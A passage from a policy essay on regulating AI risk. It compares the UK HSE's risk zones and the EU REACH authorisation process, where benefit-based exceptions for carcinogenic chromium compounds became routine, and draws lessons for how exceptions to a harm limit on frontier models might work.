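The first stage depends on the number that is hardest to measure. If the safety argument has a 5% chance of being mistaken, as assumed earlier, the safer version's full risk is about 50 times the ceiling. But its net benefit falls only to $22.4 billion, so the result of the second stage doesn't change.

HSE's zones apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable", according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. An AI regulator could define the top zone by a combination of facts that testers can check. For example, it could call a model's risk intolerable if the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon and independent testers can get past its safeguards within a month.

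A rule like this is easier to enforce than a probability limit, but it gives less information about the danger. Two models with very different risks could fall in the same zone, and the regulator would have to revise the rule as attackers and defences changed.

Some developers won't be able to show that they meet the limit, whichever kind the regulator uses. If the rules contain an exception based on benefits, those developers will ask for it.

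### When the exception becomes the usual route

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, works in a similar way. Once the EU has put a very dangerous substance on its authorisation list, companies need permission to keep using it after a set date. If a company shows that it adequately controls the risk, the European Commission must grant permission. If it can't, the Commission may still do so under Article 60, *Granting of authorisations* (2016), if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative.

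The first route isn't available for some of the most dangerous substances, including those that cause cancer and have no known safe dose. ClientEarth's *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021) says the great majority of applicants can't show adequate control, so they often have to rely on benefits. ClientEarth is a campaigning law group that has challenged these permissions in court.

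Applicants have usually succeeded. ChemSec, another campaign group, complained around 2019 that the EU had refused only one application in twelve years, according to Chemycal. The Commission said its expert committees had given positive opinions on almost all the applications processed so far, according to the European Ombudsman's June 2025 *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*. These figures cover both routes, but most applications take the second.

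The committees could be lenient with flawed applications. A 2019 judgment on BAILII, a legal database, describes an application to use DEHP, a plastic softener, in recycled PVC. One committee found that the companies hadn't shown adequate control of the risk to workers. The other found deficiencies in the companies' analysis of the benefits but still concluded that the Commission could grant permission.

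The test can have an effect even if most applications succeed, because a company with a good alternative may switch to it and never apply. Some developers similarly change their plans to avoid harming a protected nature site. The Commission has also become stricter since EU courts annulled permissions for which companies had given too little information about risks or alternatives. It gave the Ombudsman seven examples of proposed refusals, including two about dyeing textiles with a chromium compound. In two of the seven, the company withdrew its application before it could be refused.

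The exception is still in regular use. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) partly approved the use of a chromium compound for decorative chrome on coffee machines and bathroom fittings. On the same day, it approved decorative chrome for cars (European Commission, 2026). The law required both uses to have benefits that outweighed the risk and no suitable alternative. Chrome trim may support many jobs, but few people would expect it to qualify under a law that allows carcinogens only by exception.

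ClientEarth blames the way companies calculate the benefits. Companies compare refusal with business as usual, so the applicant's losses are prominent, while the gains to competitors with safer products are easy to miss. The committee that checks the analysis considers only submissions from the applicant and from a public consultation. In one application to use a chromium compound for etching plastics, the company described in detail how refusal would affect it, its workers and its market, but left the part about other effects on society empty.

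Success also brings more applications. Cefic's *Improving Authorisation and Restriction Processes* (2025), from the chemical industry's trade association, reports that the Commission had over 90 applications to decide in 2024, up from 9 in 2016. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* reports that the EU's chemicals agency received about 230 applications between 2021 and 2025, nearly 90% of them for chromium compounds.

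The Commission has three months by law to draft a decision after receiving the committees' opinions, but the Ombudsman found that it took 14.5 months on average. Companies that apply in time can keep using the substance while they wait, and the Ombudsman couldn't rule out that some were submitting incomplete applications to take advantage of this. CDX, a compliance data service, reports that the Commission has also extended many existing chromium permissions to July 2030.

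By contrast, the exception for protected nature sites has stayed rare, probably because most projects can pass the harm test after a change of plan. Many users of chromium compounds can't pass theirs at all. An AI regulator would get the same result as REACH if it set a harm limit that no developer could prove it had met and then allowed exceptions for useful models. Nearly every frontier model would qualify, and the decision would depend on the developer's own account of the benefits.

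The regulator could avoid some of this by keeping a model off the market until it had decided whether to grant an exception, and by refusing one whenever a safer version would do the same job. It should probably allow no exceptions for catastrophic risks. A developer whose model exceeds the limit for a general release could still apply to release it to a small group of vetted users, if it can show that the risk from that release is below the limit.
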